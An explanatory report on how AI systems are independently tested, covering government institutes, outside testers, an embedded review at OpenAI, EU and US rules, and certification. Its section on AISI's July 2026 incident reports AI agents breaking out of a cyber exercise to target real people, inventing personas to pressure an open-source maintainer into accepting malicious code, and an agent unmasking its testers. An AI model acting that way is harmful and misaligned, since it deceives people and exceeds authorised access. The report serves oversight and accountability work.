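| AVERI | Models, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Donors | No |
| MLCommons | Mostly models that customers can use too | Safety grades and test designs | Member organisations, including AI companies | No |

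A developer that dislikes a tester's findings can stop inviting it back, unless the tester is the EU AI Office, which has the legal power to test without an invitation. The US centre lacks that power, but the White House pressured developers several times in 2026.

### From the public interface to a desk in the building

A tester with the least access uses the public interface, like any customer. That is enough to find many flaws, but the tester may see only the system's final reply. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, gives the example of an agent booking a flight (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026). A tester who checks only that the booking is correct can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

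A developer can also give testers access to a model before release and permission to attack it. The US centre's agreements with three leading developers provided both, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. The developers waived their terms of service so that the centre's staff could try to jailbreak their models. The waiver protects the staff from the legal threats that uninvited researchers face.

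A tester with still more access can switch the safeguards off. Suppose two refund assistants each pay 1% of fraudulent claims. The first has a filter that misses 1% of fraudulent claims and a model that pays every claim it receives. The second has a filter that misses 10% and a model that pays a tenth of the fraudulent claims that reach it. They look the same from outside. But if a thief finds a way around the filters, such as writing in a language they can't process, the first assistant will pay every fraudulent claim and the second perhaps one in ten. A tester who can turn the filters off will see this difference before a thief exploits it.

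Developers may also explain how their safeguards work. In September 2025, AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it tools unavailable to the public and details of their safeguards. A tester who has the model's weights can also examine its internal activity, for example with the probes for signs of evaluation awareness.

Embedded testers work inside the company, where they can read its code, question its engineers, and examine the controls on models it uses only internally.

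Testers with better access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and less likely to report a danger that the product's other defences would prevent. But every extra person with access could leak the company's secrets. Access also matters little without time to use it, and outside testers often have too little of both. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

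### The US centre

The US government's testing centre has excellent access on paper. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these cover tests before and after release, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often remove safeguards for these tests. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

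The centre has about $10 million a year for all this. According to the Associated Press, that is an eighth of the annual budget of the centre's British counterpart, AISI, which implies about $80 million for AISI. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

The centre has also kept losing its directors. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took the job, and the White House forced him out within days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

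In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The halt was meant to last while the government implemented an executive order on AI testing that President Trump had just signed. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research.

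Some of the centre's work still becomes public. In July, AISI published a preliminary assessment, carried out jointly with the centre, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October the centre and two security agencies issued voluntary advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The centre also helped Scale AI build DualChem, a chemistry test, but Scale published the models' results. An American company about to buy an American model can't learn from any of this what the centre has found in that model.

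Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre is formally part of the Commerce Department, and some critics fear that the White House could now alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration treats model safety as a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

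Others think that working more closely with the White House could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the White House has been deciding which models companies may release and to whom, and the centre can improve those decisions only if officials there listen to it. Some of the industry's critics want a stronger centre, and OpenAI has also asked for it to have more money and support.

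Both sides may be right, because a centre could influence government without being useful to the public, for example by advising the president every week and publishing nothing. Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, so that criticism is about what might happen. But the officials whose influence worries the critics have already halted publication. A written guarantee that the centre may publish its results after removing dangerous details would answer much of the criticism without moving the centre further from the White House.

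The centre's purpose is also in some doubt. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role government testing plays if AI companies are setting up their own evaluation teams and hiring outside ones. One answer is that governments can use secret intelligence about what attackers want and can do. This is a good reason for governments to test for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a weaker one for them to test refund assistants.

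NIST's separate Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the blind tests of submitted models and still publishes scores. Its programme is closer to what the retailer needs, but it is tiny so far.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order, signed on 2 June, directed the government to design voluntary tests of how well advanced models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House met its deadline. On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that it did not release the document, disclose the measures the framework uses, or say when companies would start using it.

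The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the order's process. Agencies build a classified test of cyber abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

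Keeping the test secret stops criminals from using it to learn which attacks are worth trying. But, as with other secret tests, it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. The federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centres, which already have security clearance and take no money from the developers, check the work. This would take time and money, but it would give the test a second review without making it public.

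The framework covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Yet testing before release seems more valuable for open-weight models, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

It is unclear how voluntary participation is. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic needed government approval for the lists of partners who get early access to their most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary,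 but CNBC's sources disagreed. The government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so companies are unlikely to treat its next request as optional.

### The UK's institute

AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That money would last six years at $80 million a year. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models.

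The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI passes its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, but does not approve or ban models. Unlike the US centre, it publishes a great deal. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

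AISI's access to new models depends on the developers and on the US government. Anthropic told AISI that nobody outside the US could have its Mythos 5.1 model. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

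In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

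AISI's funding makes it independent of the companies but doesn't give it access to a model that an American developer won't share. AISI could still test the model after its public release, as any customer can, but not with the safeguards off, and people would already be using it.

AISI may never have tested the model behind the retailer's refund assistant. The institute said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best available, whereas a refund assistant may run on a small, cheap model from the previous year. If AISI did test that model, it probably checked whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and did so before several updates.

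### Brussels, Singapore and the international network

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access through an interface or to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the office uses them. Access to a model is useful only if the office has people skilled enough to examine it, and it has to compete with the companies it oversees to hire them.

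Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, can test for problems that foreign testers are likely to miss. For example, its private questions for Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot were about harmful content in Singapore. A model that behaves well in American English can still behave badly in Malay, which a British or American institute might never notice.

The New York Times lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India and Japan. Several governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members run joint tests and try to agree on how to test, but the network can't give orders to them or to companies.

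One joint exercise covered models' safety in ten languages. Another, which AISI described in July 2025, examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The retailer worries about the first two. The network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in early 2026 and met again in Seoul that July.

These exercises are useful mainly because they show how much a result depends on the tester. Suppose two institutes give the same agent the same fraud test, and one reports a failure rate of 20% and the other 40%. The difference must come from chance or from how they ran the test. For example, one may have let the agent take 50 steps and the other 500. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes an agent's measured ability, so two institutes can't compare their scores unless they have agreed on a limit. A country that tests alone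 might never discover that its result depends on a setting its testers chose for convenience.

Agreement on methods does not give the network's members equal access to models, though. Shared practices did not help AISI when the US government kept new models from it. The network can improve the tests its members are able to run, but it can't make developers give them access.

### Non-profit and commercial testers

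METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether companies could lose control of them. It doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing from them. AVERI works on how outsiders should audit AI companies. MLCommons has large AI developers among its members, which gives it expertise and some influence over the industry but also means some of the companies it grades help pay for it.

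A developer can still influence evaluators who refuse its money. Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations altogether. A non-profit that publishes a harsh report may get less access next time, and without access to leading models it has little to tell its donors. This can affect what testers write even if no company threatens them.

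Commercial testers depend more directly on their clients, and they can become a shared cause of failure when rival developers hire the same firm. IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the Israeli company Irregular was the outside tester in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models under test reached real systems. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to one underlying problem in a single test scenario.

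Independent review is concentrated too. METR reviewed OpenAI's incident, Anthropic said it was planning to have METR review its incident, and AISI said the same about an incident in its laboratory. METR also has a research agreement with the US centre. This is probably because few organisations can do such work, and METR may do it very well. But if METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it could miss it in its reviews of two leading developers and a government institute.

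### Embedded evaluation at OpenAI

In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI. CNA gives the terms:

- Each organisation sent one researcher, and the exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August.
- The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff.
- OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.
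- OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.
- OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The researchers found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

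This is deep access by the standards of the field. Testing through the public interface would not have revealed these gaps, because customers never see OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards.

The exercise was small, however, as the two researchers had only 32 working days between them, if both worked every weekday, to examine the systems of one of the world's largest AI companies. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings may have been partly out of date when the public read about them in October.

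The terms on publication are the weakest part. OpenAI has a real interest in keeping some things secret, since publicly describing an open gap would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. AI companies also fear that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals. Both concerns can be met while still letting the public know what kind of disclosure is missing. For example, METR and Redwood could state how many passages the company removed and whether they agreed with each removal, without revealing the text. They were able to disclose redactions independently in some earlier evaluations, and they said they expected more transparency in future.

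Having the outside testers return to check the fixes would also help. For now, a reader of the summary knows only that outsiders found real problems and that the company says it has fixed the important ones.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

Testers need safeguards of their own. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The machine was running a test in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network, and some of the agents had gone on to target real people and organisations.

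AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

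Nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The developers' cyber filters were also off, and AISI can't yet say how much the agents believed they were still in an exercise.

The causes were mostly ordinary. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

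The behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert came three days later, and AISI shut the test down within an hour of it. Some of the world's leading specialists in testing AI had neglected to use a system designed to watch their own agents as they worked, so the alert came from general security monitoring. They had also had a warning in April, when AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite measures to prevent this.

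After the incident AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made the three changes it promised in August and was resuming most of its testing that week:

- it had tightened the controls on internet access;
- it had added monitoring that follows a test while it runs;
- it had reassessed the design of the tests and the environments they run in.

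The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, which AISI describes as a first phase. By early December AISI was publishing major cyber results again, including the Zero Energy test that Help Net Security covered.

The changes are sensible, and AISI deserves credit for publishing a detailed and embarrassing account of its own mistakes. A commercial tester would have had more reason to stay quiet, because it could lose clients. But the evidence that the new controls work comes from AISI itself, just as the evidence for OpenAI's fixes comes from OpenAI. An outside red team could try to get an agent out of the new environment, and AISI could publish how long that took.

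Tighter controls can also make tests less realistic. According to Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models in isolated systems, by default without internet access, and to monitor them throughout. Real attackers have internet access, so a model may look less capable in such a test than it would be in their hands. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic by allowing only particular connections. It is also somewhat awkward for a developer to set the rules for the people who judge its models, even when the rules are good.

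Old results may need checking too. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cyber test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems. At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed until somebody told them. AISI is also auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed.

SC Media's commentary says that a tester who discovers three months later that it set up its equipment wrongly should be able to tell each customer whether the fault affected their runs. The retailer can require this in its contract with a red team, and can also require the team to record the version and settings used. Otherwise the retailer might keep relying on a clean result from a test that never worked.

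## How mature are these practices, and which does the law require?

The retailer with the refund assistant has to work out mostly for itself how to test the assistant and keep checking it. By contrast, a shop buying a fire alarm can ask for one that meets a published standard and pay an engineer to check it every year, and its insurer may refuse a claim if it skipped the checks.

A way of checking AI systems is mature when it has four things:

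- an agreed method, so that two specialists working separately would run the check in much the same way;
- a published standard that a buyer can name in a contract;
- routine use by ordinary operators as well as by leading developers;
- a consequence when a check fails, such as a fine, a recall or a halted launch.

By late 2026, none of the four methods had all of these.

| Method | Agreed method | Published standard | Routine use | Consequence when a check fails |
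|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Largely | Draft guidance | Rare outside specialist testers | Usually none |
| Monitoring | For simple predictions, but not for language models | No validated one for AI | Patchy | In the EU from December 2027, for high-risk systems |
| Red teaming | Partly | Voluntary guidance | Common at leading developers | Usually up to the company |
| Provider diversity | For outages, but not for cross-checks | Rules for EU banks, advice for others | Unknown | For EU banks without an exit plan |

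### Methods and standards

Companies already sell a fast-growing range of monitoring products, but there is little agreement on how to use them. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". A retailer comparing two monitoring products has no accepted measure of which would detect a bad update sooner. NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the open questions. For systems that make simple predictions, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, statisticians can at least offer tests with known false-alarm rates.

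Held-out testing is the closest of these practices to an agreed method, because most specialists would accept its basic requirements of keeping the test data secret and testing every model under the same conditions. But there is no standard for how many refund disputes the retailer should hold back or what score is good enough. A report published by NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where AI standards are urgently needed.

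NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, may help. It describes a four-stage way to design an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Each assessment is a set of "events", like those of a decathlon, which together produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. The retailer might combine a held-out test of refund disputes with a red-team exercise and a trial with a few real customers. But because each organisation designs its own assessment, two retailers could both follow the framework and get scores that can't be compared. The definitions of the four TEVV terms aren't settled either, and NIST asked for views on them during a comment period that ended on 6 October.

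In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) compiled 43 requirements for a good robustness audit from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements received strong support. This broad support makes the list credible, but it also suggests that the survey did not separate essential requirements from merely sensible ones very well.

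The practitioners also pointed out that the list omitted the system's dependence on outside components and suppliers. Owotogbe and colleagues added this as a 44th requirement, though the practitioners did not rate it. For a retailer whose assistant runs on another company's model, it may be the most important item on the list. The researchers have not yet tested whether real audits work better when auditors follow the list.

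In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried their method on two real systems. One tags documents for a large company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing. Assessors interview the people who build, run and use a system, then score both how the organisation built it and the results it produces. The method revealed problems specific to each system. But the researchers ran both trials themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that a better process causes better results. They also say that standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are at an early stage, so a retailer hiring an auditor has no reliable qualification to look for.

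Engineers have long known how to build fallbacks between providers, but researchers have not settled on one measure of how similar two models' errors are. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that security agencies advise organisations to put audit rights and continuity requirements into their suppliers' contracts. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, but it does not require them to pay for a second supplier in the meantime.

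### Guidance for when an AI agent goes wrong

In October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out in five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under these practices, operators should give each agent only the access it needs, assume that agents will often find mistakes in the controls, and red-team their own monitors. Before they let any agent resume work after an incident, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

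The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want independent auditors to assess the controls and senior managers to be satisfied with the risk before a training run, test or deployment begins. These rules are sensible, and some would have helped AISI during its July incident.

The agencies count an event as an incident only if an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This excludes much of what worries the retailer. If the refund assistant starts sending money to strangers without anyone's instruction, that could qualify, because the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The same loss does not qualify if the assistant was following instructions that a thief hid in a receipt, so the retailer would need to handle that case through its ordinary security procedures.

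Companies currently face no consequences for ignoring these practices. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and notes that they can also apply to companies that only deploy agents. If courts adopt that benchmark, a company that ignored the practices could be held liable.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a second on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. If an AI system issued wrong refunds for a week with no attacker involved, the incident would fall under the second part, which NIST may not write.

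The old guide fits AI badly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May workshop said an AI system may give different outputs when investigators try to reproduce an incident, and warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, adds that an operator who can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down much more than necessary. A log that links every refund to a version of the assistant could let the retailer reverse 200 payments instead of closing the whole service.

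### How many operators do this?

People often quote the figure that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a plan for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues take it from an earlier review, probably a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Muralidharan and colleagues, who examined FDA documents on 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found that 9.0% of the approvals contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, which collects new data as people use the device.

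That is narrower than having a plan, and it describes what the documents contain rather than what manufacturers do. A company may monitor its device carefully without the FDA's public summary mentioning it, or may promise a study and never finish it. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that buyers can rarely learn about monitoring from the public record, but weak evidence of how common monitoring is.

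Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, analysed a 2023 survey of about 2,400 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated their models' accuracy on data from their own health system. Only 44% had evaluated them for bias. These percentages may overstate how many hospitals keep checking their models, because a single evaluation in the week of installation would count, and a model can drift afterwards.

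Comparable figures for shops, insurers and public agencies are scarce. Assuming that these organisations do better than hospitals would be unwise, because hospitals have more experience of tracking harm and more reason to fear it.

Red teaming is routine among leading AI developers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that they already produce red-team results, pre-release tests and monitoring logs. This is weak evidence about whether companies that build products on those developers' models do the same. Blind testing by an outside body is rarer, and NIST's new programme has only just begun. On provider diversity, surveys of banks show which suppliers they use but not how many banks could switch suppliers quickly.

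### What the EU requires after a system goes on sale

The EU's AI Act contains some of the most detailed legal duties on deployed AI, but most of them apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, set prices for health insurance or help run critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices.

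Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently. It also mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, which is as close as the Act comes to provider diversity. As Owotogbe and colleagues explain, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, Article 15 doesn't put a number on "appropriate", so a provider and an inspector could easily disagree about whether one wrong decision in a hundred is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants.

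Under Article 72, the provider (usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name) must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring should show whether the system works.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once a provider has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, it must tell the national authority immediately. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.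 The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first informing the authority.

Companies that use a high-risk system also have duties under Article 26. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authority and stop using it. A failed check can therefore have legal consequences, but only if the company notices the failure.

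Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* points out that the Act makes monitoring compulsory while NIST finds no validated way to do it. A provider could write an excellent plan, measure response times every minute and never check whether the system's decisions were right. Until methods are accepted, an inspector will find it much easier to object to a missing document than to a poor measurement.

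### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave providers more time to prepare by postponing the Act's main high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Some papers still give the old date of August 2026, including the one by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, which came out the same month as the Omnibus.

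In practice, the Omnibus also delays the monitoring and incident-reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. These articles are in a different chapter from the duties it postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

The EU explained the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. Legal 500 stresses that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so providers may still have to comply without them.

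Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act will cover a high-risk system in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore sell recruitment software in November 2027 and stay outside the rules until it significantly redesigns the software. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also exempts software that may have been drifting for years. Worse, it gives companies a reason to put off redesigns that would make their systems more robust.

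None of this covers the refund assistant, because deciding on refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the retailer sells in the EU, its customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, a rule that has applied since August 2026. The supplier has duties of its own if its model is one of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing (red teaming) and report serious incidents. The law does not require red teaming of the retailer's product.

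### American laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, including for not following their own framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

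New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws require developers to follow a documented process. A developer that consistently follows a modest framework is therefore in a better legal position than one that sometimes breaks an ambitious one. The laws also concern only disasters, so they do not cover failures such as wrongly refused refunds, even in very large numbers.

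Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and California's 2026 legislation also addressed AI auditing. An auditor can establish from a developer's records whether the developer did what it promised, but has to test the system to establish whether it works.

| Rule | Main demand | Working system or documented process? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Working system, with no fixed pass mark |
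| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring throughout the system's life | Documented process that should test results |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Process that starts after a failure |
| California's 2025 act | A published framework and incident reports | Documented process |
| RAISE Act | Published protocols and incident reports | Documented process |
| Illinois's audits | Independent review from 2028 | Depends on what auditors examine |

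The US government has stricter rules for its own use of AI. A White House memo from April 2025 requires federal agencies to monitor the AI they use for high-impact decisions, and to stop using systems that do not meet its minimum practices. But agencies can grant waivers, and the memo does not bind private companies.

For the retailer, ordinary consumer law probably matters more than any of these. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about claiming a refund on a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The sum was only about C$800, and few customers will go to a tribunal over a small purchase such as a kettle. Claims like this can lead to penalties for a failure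 that one determined customer notices, but they are unlikely to reveal a gradual decline.

### Should independent bodies certify AI systems?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose filling the gaps with certificates from independent bodies. They draw on George Akerlof's argument about used cars: if buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, and honest sellers have little reason to offer it. Similarly, a supplier that spends heavily on red teaming can't charge more for its model if a rival makes the same claims in its marketing. Honest disclosure can even hurt the careful supplier, because competitors and opposing lawyers can use it as a list of the product's weaknesses.

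The paper supports this with a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small, and investors can agree with a virtuous statement without having to act on it. Still, the gap fits the argument that buyers would value safety more if they could see it.

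A certificate could become common without a law requiring it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for protecting customers' data. Suppliers adopted it because large customers refused to buy without it. If a few big retailers required a certificate for refund assistants, their suppliers would probably get one.

A comparison of ten existing schemes and laws found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only one, a Swiss consumer label called the Digital Trust Label, received a strong rating for giving the market useful information. A company can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and still sell a product that helps nobody, because the standard covers the company's management.

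Critics can reply that certifying systems with immature tests would create false confidence. Suppose 100 refund assistants are on sale and 40 of them are bad. A weak certification test passes 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, so it certifies 57 good assistants and 24 bad ones. The certificate is somewhat informative, since 30% of certified assistants are bad, compared with 40% of all those on sale. But suppose buyers used to run their own checks, which caught 80% of the bad assistants and let eight into use. If they now trust the certificate and skip those checks, 24 bad assistants will go into use, three times as many as before. If they keep checking, and the two checks miss different faults, only about five will.

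This has happened outside AI. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified its quality system. PIP hid the silicone from the inspectors, who reviewed its procedures but did not test the implants. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time French authorities withdrew them in 2010.

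Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer a related objection, that organisations cannot yet measure what a certificate would promise. They argue that leading developers already produce much of the evidence, so certifiers would mainly have to standardise and verify it. They propose a basic certificate based on what companies can measure now and higher tiers that require stronger evidence, with thresholds that rise as methods improve. They also answer critics who would prefer regulation, arguing that laws arrive slowly and certificates can work in the meantime. The EU has postponed its rules, which gives some support to that argument.

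Their answer on feasibility is less convincing for deployed systems. Leading developers mostly produce evidence about their own models and services, but the retailer needs evidence about an assistant with its own instructions, payment tool and customers. Tiers may not prevent false confidence either, because a shopper or a busy purchasing manager may see the badge without noticing the tier.

A narrower certificate would avoid much of the danger. It could state that an independent tester ran a named version of the assistant on 3,000 unseen refund disputes in English, that the assistant paid no forbidden refunds, and that the result expires after six months or at the next update, whichever comes first. By the 3/*n* rule, that result would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.1% on independent disputes of that kind. Such a certificate would be expensive to renew and hard to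 advertise, so suppliers are likely to prefer a broad one that lasts for years. Buyers would have to insist on the narrow one.

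## Does strong national testing capacity make systems reliable in the field?

Face recognition offers the best evidence on this question, because national bodies have tested it independently for more than two decades. The software improved enormously in that time, but police in the US and Britain still put innocent people at risk by searching with poor photographs, choosing lax settings or treating a possible match as proof.

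### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software does two main jobs. In verification, it compares two photographs, such as one taken of a traveller and the one in their passport. In identification, it compares one photograph, called the probe, with every picture in a database. Identification is harder because each extra picture adds another chance of a false match.

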